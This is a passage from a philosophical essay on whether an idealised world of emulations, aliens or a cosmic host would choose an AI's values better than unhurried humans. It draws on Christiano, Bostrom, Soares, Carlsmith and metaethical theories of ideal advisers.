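Suppose the AI starts to pursue the idealised world's answer, and 50 years later nearly everyone finds the result horrible. If the function gives no weight to their objections, the AI will carry on, as its definition requires. Humans who chose for themselves could make the same mistake. But they would have good reasons to include a way to amend the function, because they or their descendants would have to live with the result, and they would have long experience of laws that turned out badly.

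However, people who can amend a utility function can also spoil it. Dai asks how to prevent even "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values. An AI that answered every request helpfully might, over a few generations, leave people vain and unable to tolerate disagreement, and they might then vote to weaken the parts of the function that protected anyone else. They could not change an idealised world's fixed answer. So whether it is better to allow amendments depends on whether later people are likely to judge better or worse than the hypothetical people did.

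An idealised world might choose worse than unhurried humans mainly because more things have to go right. It needs suitable people who know enough about our world. They have to keep their judgement, repair their errors, stop at a sensible time, and stay free of the AI's influence. The AI has to understand their answer, and someone has to be able to fix it later. If each of these eight conditions has an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 0.95^8, or about 66%. Unhurried humans also have to keep their judgement, repair their errors and stop in time, but they largely avoid the other five conditions, so their chance would be 0.95^3, or about 86%. These figures are invented, and they leave out advantages that an idealised world may have, such as inhabitants who don't stand to gain property from the answer. Those advantages would have to outweigh the extra risks.

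Christiano's later comments are consistent with this. He called the judgement of an idealised self a useful guide to what is good, but said it doesn't really work as a definition. He thought the guide was most useful to people busy fending off catastrophe, and expected it to lose its value quickly once they had dealt with the most urgent or obvious problems. He thought every form of idealisation had drawbacks, because even simple improvements could shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires or between members of a group.

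An idealised world could avoid many of these risks by leaving the choice to humans. Christiano has recommended instructions like "do whatever it is that people want", which would lead an AI to ask people, and which he considers much less fragile than a description of their values. The emulated person could tell the AI to protect humans from catastrophe and let them take as long as they liked to decide. The humans would then make the final choice themselves, and W would equal H apart from any damage the AI did along the way. But someone who had spent a million years on the question might find it hard to hand the decision back to people who had barely started.

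## Taking values from a civilisation that does not descend from ours

All the choosers so far start out as humans, so a blind spot that every human shares could follow them into the idealised world. Aliens would at least have different blind spots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, suggested taking an AI's goals from alien civilisations, though not because he expected aliens to be wiser. He wanted a goal simple enough to program if people ran out of time to build something like coherent extrapolated volition. (In American football, a Hail Mary is a long pass that a losing team throws in desperation.)

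### Asking aliens for a program

In the earliest version, the AI would copy whatever it thinks alien superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) build. It could only guess what they build, so someone would have to tell it how to judge whether a guess is close enough. For example, we consider a large person more similar to a small person than to a cylinder of the same size and mass, but a crude physical measure of similarity might rank them the other way.

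Bostrom then considers having the AI follow instructions instead:

1. The AI searches its model of the universe, and of any other universes it believes in, for alien superintelligences.
2. It predicts how they would reply if a message appeared in front of them that described the AI's situation and asked for a program to run.
3. It runs that program.

Nobody sends the message, so even if the aliens are real, their reply is as hypothetical as what the emulated person types in Christiano's 2012 version.

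We would ask an alien civilisation because it would be much better than we are at putting values into code. Nobody on Earth knows how to write a program that carries out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, but an alien superintelligence might send us one. The program could have the AI learn about humans, so the aliens wouldn't need to know anything about us. Bostrom accepts that the aliens might send a program that carries out their own wishes instead, but he hopes there is a reasonable chance that those wishes are somewhat friendly to humans.

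In another variant, the AI would want aliens to make an object that takes few resources to make, such as a particular data file. In return, it would let them influence its actions, even though the two sides never communicate.

### Choosing whom to ask

The AI needs to recognise a superintelligence inside its own model of the world, and the designers have to specify how before the AI has developed that model. They also have to define what an alien would do if the message appeared. An alien that found the message might conclude that it was in somebody's thought experiment and answer differently as a result.

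Bostrom considers having the AI look for real "beacons" instead of a hypothetical message. Aliens might build these beacons in the hope that an AI like ours would search for them. But aliens who had never heard of us couldn't do much for particular people on Earth, and they might waste enormous resources competing to build the most beacons.

If the AI consults many aliens, it has to combine their replies. One suggestion is to keep their programs in secure compartments and let them negotiate a joint proposal. An alien that made a million copies of itself might then get a million representatives in the negotiation, so Bostrom would count only superintelligences that arose independently. That rule gives each of them a reason to stop others from arising, although they would usually be too far apart to do so.

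The designers would also like to consult only friendly aliens, but if they could program a test for human-friendly values, they would hardly need the aliens. They would have to select for a simpler trait that tends to accompany friendliness. Bostrom suggests, without endorsing the idea, preferring superintelligences that began as something like brain emulations over those that came from genetic algorithms, which improve programs by repeated variation and selection. The AI could also consider how long a civilisation took to go from some earlier milestone to its first superintelligence. Any such rule relies on a theory about which histories produce friendliness, and we have only one history to test it on.

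The aliens who reply may also be unrepresentative. The essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists reasons why an advanced civilisation might leave others alone. It might be hiding from enemies, or shutting down for billions of years until the universe is cold enough to compute more efficiently. John Smart hypothesises that advanced civilisations value one another's differences and think it wrong to send messages that would make the recipients more alike. Such a civilisation might send back an empty program. If the AI ignored empty replies, it would take its goals from the civilisations most willing to make decisions for others.

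### Good programmers with bad values

Someone who can turn any set of values into a working program may still have terrible values. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can build successors that want the same, has completely solved the problem of encoding values.

Some of the superintelligences in the AI's model of the world may be like this. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, guessed in a 2022 essay that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with AIs that don't share their goals. If each of those species left one superintelligence behind, and each of the others built one that did share its goals, a third of the replies would come from AIs that would have horrified their makers. The other species' skill at building AIs that share their goals isn't evidence that those species are kind. Soares thinks a species with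 a hive mind might find building such an AI easier than we do, because it wouldn't be in a rush. If it succeeded, its AI would pursue whatever the hive wanted.

Even aliens who wished us well could send a bad program. In an online discussion about bargaining with aliens, one participant worried that the aliens might bargain for each human to get something like freedom and a budget of wishes, rather than for humanity's extrapolated volition. The participant feared that many humans might not survive this.

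To get a good program, we need aliens who can write it, want to help us, and understand what helping us involves. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to expect that they could write it. But turning values into code is an engineering problem, which humans with unlimited time could work on for as long as they needed, so the aliens would need better values to do better than those humans.

### How good an alien future would be

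Soares compared four ways in which the part of the universe that we could reach might be used. He ranked them from best to worst:

1. Humans build a superintelligence and succeed in giving it the goals they would ideally want.
2. Humans carry on without ever building one.
3. A randomly chosen alien species carries out its own extrapolated volition.
4. Humans build a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

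He expects a large drop in value at each step, and guesses that this would hold even after excluding aliens who are sadists or who fill the universe with something worthless. If so, aliens who passed a perfect version of Bostrom's filter would still do worse than the humans. But he calls these impressions vague, and finds it much harder to compare aliens with unassisted humans than with a badly built AI.

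His estimates for the second scenario are fairly optimistic. If nobody conquers or destroys humanity, his odds imply about a 14% chance that humans achieve at least 95% of what the future could be worth, and a 68% chance of a lesser but still wonderful outcome. Unhurried humans should do at least as well, since they face no catastrophe and can build a superintelligence whenever they are ready.

Aliens rank low partly because of how human kindness arose. Soares suggests that our ancestors relied on people outside their families, weren't clever enough to calculate exactly when kindness would benefit them, and developed too quickly for evolution to narrow their sympathies again. Other species may have a different history. He imagines ant-people who trade with humans only because a treaty backed by force stops them from killing us and laying eggs in our corpses. Humans might grow fond of them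 anyway. But if the ant-people were about to wipe out a gentler, less advanced species, he thinks we should try to protect it and shouldn't care about it any less for the sake of compromise.

Soares gives odds of two or three to one that few advanced aliens are conscious, setting aside a one-in-four chance that his model of consciousness is badly wrong. He therefore expects most alien futures to be neither wonderful nor terrible by human standards. Aliens who share some of our concerns could produce unusually good futures but also unusually bad ones, because setting out to cause pain usually requires a notion of it. On balance, he expects these shared concerns to help.

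Soares thinks it would probably be good for humans to meet aliens, even though humans would then control less of the universe, because much of the value would come from the two civilisations' dealings with each other. But in Bostrom's proposal, humans and aliens never meet. The aliens' program determines what happens here, and the two civilisations lose what they might have learned from each other unless the program provides for it.

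One might suspect Soares of favouring his own species. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* lists this bias among the existing arguments on the subject, without endorsing any. Another argument is that humans are unusually compassionate among Earth's animals, and so may be more compassionate than other intelligent species. A third is that a civilisation descended from humans might cause more suffering than others, because we can suffer and our enemies might threaten what we care about. According to the essay, no existing work has studied in depth whether human or alien civilisations would create more value.

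Some people conclude from this ignorance that we should expect about the same value from both. Others have replied in online discussions that we can influence what future humans do but not what aliens do. That is a good reason to try to improve the human future, but it doesn't show that the human future would be better on average. Soares would reply that human values contain many detailed demands, and an independently evolved species is unlikely to share all of them. This argument works if we judge by human values, including the human concern for other creatures, and he believes there is no other standard. A moral realist could disagree.

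### Handing over the universe

Christiano discussed a related choice in a 2018 essay on which AIs would make good successors to humanity. He defined a good successor as one he would rather put in control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what humans want. If an AI that does what humans want is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than 90 but can still be worse than that AI. Christiano prefers the AI that does what humans want mainly because it lets people keep thinking before they do anything irreversible, which makes it the option closest to humans with unlimited time.

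His example of a possible good successor is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of Earth. When it is slightly less mature than ours, we would show it the real world and hand over control. He considers this wildly impractical, but uses it to argue that some AIs without our goals might deserve the universe. If every civilisation did the same, each would give up its own world and receive another, and none would have to accept the 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could spoil the exchange by accepting a new world while keeping their old one. To prevent this, the simulators would test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to someone else, and release only those who would.

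Readers of the essay doubted that the simulators could do this. To see whether the simulated people would release a third civilisation, the simulators might have to simulate them running a simulation of their own. Christiano thought many smaller trials would be enough, with individuals and groups making the relevant decisions under different conditions. The test would at least be based on how aliens behave, which makes it more informative than Bostrom's clues about their origins. But it measures willingness to cooperate, and a civilisation could keep every bargain with its equals and still farm animals as cruelly as we do.

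Christiano also appeals to the golden rule. If we would want aliens to give us a chance if our positions were reversed, perhaps we should give them one. This argument rests on fairness, so it could be right even if the aliens would use the universe less well than we would. He warns against assuming that whatever AI we create will deserve our sympathy, and compares the AIs we might build to an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space pursuing some equivalent of profit. He guesses that good successors might recover 25% of the lost value, but says that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

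### Deferring to a cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) went further than the Hail Mary paper and argued that we may have a duty to respect what other civilisations want. His "cosmic host" is whatever being or group of beings has the dominant preferences across all of existence. It might include advanced aliens, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks that such a host probably exists and may have norms, and that we should build a superintelligence that respects them.

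Bostrom gives several moral reasons for this. The norms might be part of what morality is. Ordinary good manners might also require us to follow them. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, for example, you leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. His third reason is that the host probably knows more about ethics than we do. A typical member of the host is far ahead of us in nearly every other subject. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, he sees little reason to expect our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, to find them more reliably than that member would.

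Only the third reason suggests that aliens would choose better values than we would, and as it stands it supports just the delegation claim. The host is far ahead of present-day humans, but humans with unlimited time could catch up in those other subjects. Bostrom suggests that we might keep our options open until we hear from the host or come closer to being its equal.

He also points out that waiting could make people worse. Behind a veil of ignorance like Rawls's, even selfish people have a reason to protect the weak, but they lose that reason once they learn that they are strong. If humans with unlimited time learned that they were the most powerful civilisation for a billion light years, they might lose interest in being fair to the others. Aliens who chose for us would have no such stake in our part of the universe, unless they used their program to claim it.

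The host's norms might also reflect its members' power more than their wisdom. Bostrom mentions one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of available energy as possible voting rules. He also considers a host that consists mostly of AIs whose makers failed to give them the right goals. If such failures usually led to the same goal, those AIs might prefer that we fail too, since our AI would then share their goal.

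*What can we say about the cosmic host* sets out the assumptions behind the argument in order, with each depending on the ones before it. The civilisations must be rational in some sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the universe at large. Those preferences must give us moral or practical reasons to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. The essay points out that humility is of little practical use unless we know what the norms are. It also reports early tests in which language models kept a human-centred outlook even after being given written principles to the contrary. Those tests concern what present models prefer, so they are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could discover.

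### Beating unhurried humans, and beating a failed attempt

Aliens could choose better than humans with unlimited time only if humans have a fault that time doesn't cure, and the aliens lack that fault without having a worse one. A species whose parents never know which children are theirs, and which therefore never developed favouritism towards relatives, might divide resources more fairly than any human society. But its members might also see nothing wrong with letting a child die if another could replace it.

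The designers would need a way to pick out the right species despite sharing the human fault themselves. The aliens would have to answer for our benefit, and the AI would have to predict their answer correctly. Humans with unlimited time would also have to fail to learn the same lesson, even though they could study imagined aliens for as long as they liked and perhaps meet real ones. Each condition is possible, but nothing in Bostrom's or Christiano's arguments makes it likely that all of them hold.

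A failed human attempt is much easier to beat. Let q be the chance that a hurried human attempt to specify good values succeeds, and s the chance that the Hail Mary works as intended. If a successful human attempt is worth 100, the aliens' program is worth 10 and any failure is worth 0, the Hail Mary is the better bet when

10 × s > 100 × q

With s at 50%, this means q has to be below 5%. People who expect to fail almost every time might reasonably take the Hail Mary. That choice agrees with Soares's ranking of a random alien species above an AI with the wrong goals. Bostrom similarly calls the approach a second-best, to fall back on if nobody works out in time how to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

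The aliens' program could be worth much more than 10 if satisfying human values takes only modest resources. Suppose the AI controls 100 billion galaxies and divides them equally among 1,000 alien programs, of which only ten care about humans. Together, those ten get a billion galaxies. If we mainly want everyone to have a long and happy life, that is plenty, and the result might be worth 90. With s still at 50%, the Hail Mary would then be the better bet if q was below 45%. But if each additional happy life matters as much as the last, as classical utilitarians believe, 1% of the galaxies is worth only about 1% as much as all of them.

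## What "better" means when the chooser may also set the standard

Soares judged alien futures by human values, and a moral realist would have judged them by a different standard. Comparing an idealised world with humans who have unlimited time raises the same difficulty. Suppose the humans would fill the galaxies with trillions of separate people living long, free lives, while the idealised world would use the same galaxies for a single enormous mind in a state no human can describe. Nobody can say which chose better without a standard for comparing the two futures.

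The standard for "better" might come from facts that don't depend on anyone, from the attitudes of an idealised judge, from the values people hold today, or from the act of choosing. Under some of these standards, evidence could show whether the idealised world would choose better, while under others the claim that it would is true or false by definition.

### Facts that don't depend on anyone

If moral realism is true, some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. The two choosers are then like two surveyors estimating the height of a mountain. Either could come closer to the right answer, so parity and superiority can each be true or false. The argument from many separate attempts fits this standard best, because the jury theorem applies only when there is a right answer for the majority to find.

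A realist could also skip the idealised world and tell the AI to find the moral facts itself. According to Haggstrom (2014), Bostrom calls this option "moral rightness" and discusses it as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition.

Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* includes two kinds of realism. In the first, there are facts about what everyone should value, and species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover them and so come to share similar preferences. Both choosers would then probably arrive at similar values, which supports parity. In the second, part of an intelligent being's mind can discover moral facts and be motivated by them, but that part doesn't fully control what the being does. Its final values are a compromise between morality and whatever else it wants. An idealised world could then choose better even if both groups knew the same moral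 truths, because its inhabitants might have fewer private interests competing with morality.

Realists also have to explain how anyone finds out the facts. If human intuitions have no connection with those facts, which is the conclusion of some evolutionary debunking arguments, a million more years of thought or a thousand copies of the same people wouldn't help, and an idealised world of humans could get closer to the facts only by luck.

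### A good that nobody wants

Even if the idealised world found the moral facts, we might not care about them, however well we understood them. Carlsmith raises this possibility with an example in which future philosophers prove that people ought to make as much helium as possible, and everyone understands the proof but still has no desire for helium.

Externalist realism allows this, because it treats knowing what is good and caring about it as separate. Under internalist realism, anyone who fully understood why helium was good would come to want it. Carlsmith finds the internalist version more appealing but hard to make sense of, since it requires facts that can change anyone's motives, whatever they wanted before.

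If internalist realism is true, unhurried humans who understood the case for helium would start making it, and the idealised world would have no lasting advantage. If externalist realism is true, humans might accept the proof and still choose friendship and music. An idealised world designed so that its inhabitants follow the moral facts, whatever they are, would choose helium. Its choice would be better, so the superiority claim would be true, but hardly any human would want an AI to act on it.

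An externalist realist could reply that our indifference to helium would be a fault we should try to repair. This reply is consistent, but people who don't care about helium may not care about repairing the fault either.

### From an ideal observer to an ideal adviser

People who doubt that there are independent moral facts can let a judge's attitudes determine what is good. Roderick Firth gave the best-known version of this view in 1952. On his account, to call something right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. The observer's approval makes an act right, whereas on a realist theory it could only be evidence that the act was right.

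Peter Railton's 1986 version identifies a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. If you feel like going to the cinema, you should look up what time the film starts, but your fully informed self would already know and so wouldn't want to look it up. Railton therefore asks what that self would want for you as you are now. Connie Rosati later named such accounts ideal adviser theories. In 1989, David Lewis required less of the adviser, who has to be able to imagine the options accurately but doesn't have to know everything.

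Idealising subjectivism is the view that what is valuable for you depends on what an idealised version of you would value. It explains how people can be wrong about what to value even if there are no independent moral facts. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. An unwelcome consequence of the view is that someone whose idealised self wanted only to cause suffering would make no mistake in causing it.

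What this view implies about the parity and superiority claims depends on who counts as the idealised version of us:

- If the idealised world does, its choice is the best possible by definition. Until 1960, a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre, and nobody could have shown that the bar was slightly too short. In the same way, nobody could show that this world had chosen badly. Unhurried humans would do worse whenever they chose something that it rated lower.
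- If unhurried humans do, their choice is the best possible by definition. The idealised world can match them but can't do better.
- If someone else does, such as a fully informed version of each person, then both choosers are trying to predict that judge's verdict, and either could come closer.

If the first two both count and they disagree, each choice is best by its own standard, and there is no further fact about which is better.

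If the single enormous mind is best only because we named the idealised world as the judge, that gives us no reason to build the AI, since we still need a reason to have named that judge. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by the LessWrong user crazy88 and a co-author, distinguishes two uses of extrapolation. It could define what is valuable for a person, but then it would have to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. It could instead help an AI find out what is valuable, which only requires enough accuracy to lead to a good place to live. The paper proposes extrapolation for the second use. Anyone who does the same can't claim that their method is better by definition, because another method could be more accurate.

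### One adviser and many lives

Several philosophers have doubted that an ideal adviser is possible. David Sobel recalls in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that he, Rosati, David Velleman and Don Loeb questioned whether one person could know what every available life would be like. Sobel's example was that someone who has already kissed one person can't experience kissing another as a first kiss, so nobody can compare all their possible first kisses from experience.

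In earlier work, Sobel considered giving the adviser amnesia. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives another, and gets all the memories back at the end. He raised four objections to ideal advisers, two of them about this procedure, and crazy88 and the co-author apply them to extrapolated volition:

- An adviser's outlook changes over time, so the adviser at one moment may contradict the adviser at another.
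- Suddenly remembering a life, alongside a thousand others, may be very different from living it. An adviser who remembers being a monk may no longer be able to judge the monk's life as the monk did.
- Getting all those memories back might drive the adviser mad.
- An adviser who is used to perfection might decide that someone as limited as you would be better off dead.

They suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament. A computer simulates many versions of the person, starting from different times and developing in different ways, and some of these versions vote and trade with one another. Nobody has to live every life, so there is no need for amnesia, and the votes combine the conflicting advice. They think this may answer the first three objections but not the last. It also creates new problems. No member has the experience to compare every life, and if most of the person's possible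 lives would end in madness, a parliament chosen at random would have mostly mad members.

An idealised world with many inhabitants already resembles this parliament, because one person can live as a monk while another raises eight children, and they can compare their experiences. But this gives it no advantage over actual humanity, which has more than eight billion people living different lives. The fourth objection may even favour the humans. People who had spent a million years with an unlimited computer might think ordinary human life hardly worth preserving. Humans with unlimited time might come to agree, but probably only gradually, and people who still lived ordinary lives could object along the way.

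### Why idealise at all?

In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) argues that idealising makes sense only if there is something independent to get right. You make sure your watch has a good battery and a clean mechanism because these help it show the correct time. If the correct time were, by definition, whatever your watch showed, you would not have that reason to clean it. Similarly, if there are independent facts about value, it makes sense to ask someone well informed and careful. But Enoch asks why, if people's attitudes create value, the attitudes of an imaginary, improved person should count and your actual ones shouldn't.

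He considers several other justifications. One is that idealised attitudes give more plausible verdicts than actual ones, but he thinks a theory needs further support, since many theories could give those verdicts. Another is that people already reason this way, for example by trying to imagine an option more fully before they decide. He replies that they do so because they assume there are independent facts to discover. He accepts that his objection has less force against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, as several defenders of idealisation do.

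The best reply is Sobel's argument that desires based on a false picture of something aren't really desires for that thing. Suppose a woman wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't available. Better information would let her form a desire about the marriage she would actually have.

Sobel compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. The experimenters might clean the taster's palate between samples, keep the taster equally hungry each time, and vary the order of the flavours. They can choose these precautions without knowing which flavour will win, so nobody can accuse them of rigging the test. The precautions help the taster learn independent facts about what each flavour tastes like, but the taster's preference still settles which is best. In his later reply,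 *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch again asks why these theories privilege some of our responses over others.

The ice-cream reply is a convincing reason to inform people about their options, but it doesn't cover everything that designers might want to put in an idealised world. If they removed the inhabitants' favouritism towards their own families, they would be changing the taster as well as cleaning the palate. The reply also depends on the taster being like you. Sobel points out that when we sensibly ask local people which restaurants are good, we ask those whose tastes we expect to resemble ours. The less the inhabitants of an idealised world resemble us, the less we can learn from their enthusiasm for the single enormous mind about whether we would like it.

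This allows a limited version of the superiority claim. An idealised world might choose better if it could show its inhabitants more accurately than real life could what different futures would be like, without changing what sort of people they were. Letting them try a way of life and then restoring the original community might help.

### Which idealised world?

Someone has to decide what counts as an improvement. Carlsmith considers three ways idealising subjectivists could do this, and argues that they have no good option.

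They could look for a process that is best whatever anyone thinks of it, such as giving people full information. But someone who knew everything would still have to decide how much to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple, elegant principle. That person might also be unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, called galaxy Joe, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness but probably isn't conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong, and he doubts there is always a fact of the matter.

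Another option is to use whichever process of reflection people favour now. But people disagree about which process is best, and often have conflicting views themselves. This option would also leave their present opinions about how to reflect uncorrected, even though all their other opinions could be revised. For example, someone who favoured never questioning their childhood religion would have an idealised self who never questioned it.

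The remaining possibility is to use the process that people would favour after idealisation, but this is circular, like defining the best voting system as the one that people would elect under the best voting system. Some processes do lead people to approve of them, but bad processes can do this too. The viewer converted by the paperclip marketer's advert would approve of the advert. So if the inhabitants of an idealised world, or humans with unlimited time, approve of how they reached their answer, that is very weak evidence that the answer is good.

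There is also no obvious point at which to stop idealising. Suppose someone defines value as whatever ten copies of you would agree on after a thousand years. Carlsmith wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. If the ten copies define value, a hundred copies who disagree with them must be wrong, even if the hundred have noticed a flaw in the ten's reasoning. Most people would say the hundred had found a mistake, which suggests that most people never really accepted the ten copies' verdict as the definition of value.

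Carlsmith's problem of indeterminacy arises if small differences in the process lead to different values. Dai's list includes the possibility that your conclusions would depend on whether you drank coffee before you started. If the idealised world would choose the single mind after coffee and trillions of separate lives without it, then W has more than one value, and so does the standard if the same world sets it.

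Some comparisons might still hold. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. If every version of the idealised world would abolish factory farming and unhurried humans would keep it, the humans would have chosen worse in that respect by every version's standard. The question about the single mind would have no answer, because the versions disagree about it. In the bleakest possibility on Dai's list, there are no facts about what anyone should value, or even about what is rational, and neither claim could be true in the sense a realist intends.

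### What people value today

A more familiar standard is what we value now. In its simplest form, our present opinions settle the matter. A later or wiser chooser could then correct our factual mistakes but not our values, so we could choose about as well today and would have little reason to delegate the choice. The same standard would also have given earlier people's values this authority. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines the ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle.

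Arbital favours a version that allows people to be wrong. On this view, our present minds determine the standard, but they include our willingness to learn facts and consider arguments, and our views about which arguments are legitimate. What is right is what we would conclude if someone extrapolated all of this. A pill that made you think murder was right would change what you want, but it wouldn't make murder right.

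Arbital compares this to counting apples. Human brains determine what we mean when we ask how many apples are on a table, but they don't determine the answer. If there were six apples and a pill made you see seven, there would still be six. Similarly, Yudkowsky's essay *The Meaning of Right* describes what is right as an abstract computation that is "not tied to the state of anyone's brain".

This view is closely related to Railton's, and if the idealised world is the extrapolation of our present minds, its choice is again best by definition. Otherwise, both choosers can be wrong. Over a million years, unhurried humans might drift towards values that we would reject even after hearing every good argument for them. Their final choice would then be a mistake by this standard, even if each generation was happy with its own small change, and an idealised world that had drifted less would choose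 better.

The least powerful idealised worlds might therefore do best. The values of QACI's user, for example, could drift only through the notes. A community with an unlimited computer and millions of years to itself could end up with values much further from ours than real humans would.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay on idealised values argued that trusting a long process of reflection is riskier for people who already have firm convictions. They could lose something they think is worth fighting for, in exchange for the somewhat arbitrary result of a process they don't understand, while people who are very unsure what they value have little to lose.

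People can be firmly convinced and wrong, as slave owners were. It is also hard to explain why people alive today should set the standard for everyone who comes later. Arbital ties the standard to each person at a single moment, so someone from 1800 would have had their own standard, and so will someone born in 2300.

### Values that people make by choosing

Carlsmith calls his remaining problem passivity. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and then you get full information. If you now ask what you should do, the answer is whatever you would do in exactly your situation. You would do what you should, so you have to ask again. At some point you have to choose without trying to copy someone wiser.

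The inhabitants of an idealised world are in this position, because everyone else defers to them and they have nobody to defer to. They can delay the decision by asking colleagues or starting another round, but eventually someone has to decide.

Carlsmith, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, suggests that some of these choices create a value instead of discovering one. He doubts that what most people would value after endless reflection is already determined, in the way a seed may determine what tree it will become. A friend of his was upset to think that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend doesn't have to accept that self's authority. What the friend would value under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to choose how to respond to it.

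If this is right, the idealised world can't discover the answer to a question that our values leave open, because there isn't one yet. Suppose that nothing people currently care about settles whether trillions of separate lives are better than the single mind. Before they choose, neither is better for them. If they commit themselves to separate lives, those become better for them, and if the idealised world chose the single mind, its choice is worse. Its choice can be as good as theirs only if they commit themselves to the same thing.

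The idealised world could still do better on questions that our existing concerns settle. In another of Carlsmith's examples, he and a friend find a deer caught in barbed wire. They know that no moral facts exist beyond the natural world, but they see that the deer is in pain, and they free it. If humans with unlimited time forgot about wild animals and the idealised world remembered them, the idealised world would choose better by concerns that people already have.

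One worry is that a choice with no standard to meet is arbitrary, like picking one of two identical tins of soup. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out a full answer, but he points out that we are indifferent between the tins and care a great deal about the choices he has in mind. This shows that the choices matter to us, but not that one of them could be correct.

The table gives the results for each standard:

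| What sets the standard | Parity (W = H) | Superiority (W > H) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent moral facts | Can be true or false | Can be true or false |
| The idealised world | True if humans choose the same thing, or something it rates as highly | True if humans choose something it rates lower; W can never be below H |
| Unhurried humans | True if the idealised world chooses the same thing, or something they rate as highly | False by definition |
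| A different idealised judge | Can be true or false | Can be true or false |
| Present values | Can be true or false | Can be true or false |
| Choosing, where existing values leave the question open | True only if humans choose the same thing | False by definition |
| Choosing, where existing values settle the question | Can be true or false | Can be true or false |

To argue from evidence that the idealised world would choose better, one needs a standard that neither chooser sets. Independent moral facts could provide one, but many supporters of these proposals find such facts hard to believe in. That leaves them with present values or a different idealised judge, and they then have to explain why that standard should have authority.

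### The value of choosing for ourselves

Even if people discover their values instead of creating them, it may matter who makes the choice. Suppose a matchmaker who is never wrong offers to choose your spouse. You might prefer to choose for yourself, even if you expected a slightly less happy marriage, because you want your life to be partly your own work. Humanity might have a similar reason to choose its own utility function.

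This argument is a reconstruction, although it fits Carlsmith's view that nobody else can take over the responsibility for choosing. To make it more exact, let a be the value of having made the choice ourselves, on the same scale as W and H. The idealised world then does better overall only if

W > H + a

Suppose W is 90 and H is 80. If a is 5, the idealised world's choice is still better, by 90 to 85, but if a is 15, the human choice is better, by 95 to 90. If W equals H, any positive a makes the human choice better, so an idealised world that only matched our judgement would leave us worse off.

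However, most of those who live with the choice won't have made it. If a utility function lasts for a billion years, people born near the end will have had no more say in it than if the idealised world had chosen it. Farm animals won't have had a say either. Even among the people who did choose, the losing side in a close vote may not feel the result is theirs. These objections suggest that *a* should be small compared with the difference between a wonderful future and a terrible one. It could still be decisive if the futures chosen by humans and by the idealised world were about equally good.

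People can also delegate a choice and still make it their own. For example, a country can ask a foreign commission to draft its constitution, then debate the draft and vote for it. But if an AI acts directly on its best guess about what an idealised world would choose, people don't get to debate that choice or vote on it first.

Carlsmith sometimes imagines a civilisation of ghosts that starts with a copy of himself. The ghosts can travel anywhere, invite other people to join them and take as long as they like to work out what they value. He would trust them a great deal at first, and less as they became harder to understand. He treats them as advisers, so he can learn from their conclusions without having to accept them. Humans with unlimited time could treat an idealised world the same way and keep the value of choosing for themselves. But people facing a catastrophe might not have time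 to consider the advice before an AI had to act on it.

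## Whether careful reflection leads to the same values from different starting points

Humans could most easily accept advice from an idealised world if it matched what they would have concluded anyway. It would match if reflection converges, meaning that different starting points, or different orders of reflection, lead to the same values. The idealised world and humans with unlimited time would then choose the same utility function, and the parity claim would be true by any standard. If reflection doesn't converge, one may choose a better utility function than the other, or they may choose different ones with no fact about which is better.

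Some choosers might converge while others don't. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, distinguishes three possibilities, which have different consequences for the proposals:

- Beings with different preferences hardly ever converge. An idealised world would then match humans only by copying them closely, or by luck.
- Humans converge with one another, but aliens and AIs generally don't converge with them. Christiano's emulated person might then do as well as the whole of humanity, but Bostrom's aliens probably wouldn't.
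- A fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs all converge. It would then matter much less whom the designers chose.

Forethought thinks that convergence among humans, but not between humans and aliens, is less likely than many people believe. It argues that shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to exactly the same values. If humans did converge, something about the world itself would have to lead them there, and it might lead aliens there too.

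### When the order of the questions decides the answer

Suppose a society has three options for the galaxies it can reach. It can fill them with trillions of separate people (A), use them for a single enormous mind (B), or leave nearly all of them untouched (C). It cares about three things, which rank the options differently:

| Consideration | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of experience | A | B | C |
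| Avoiding suffering | B | C | A |
| Keeping options open | C | A | B |

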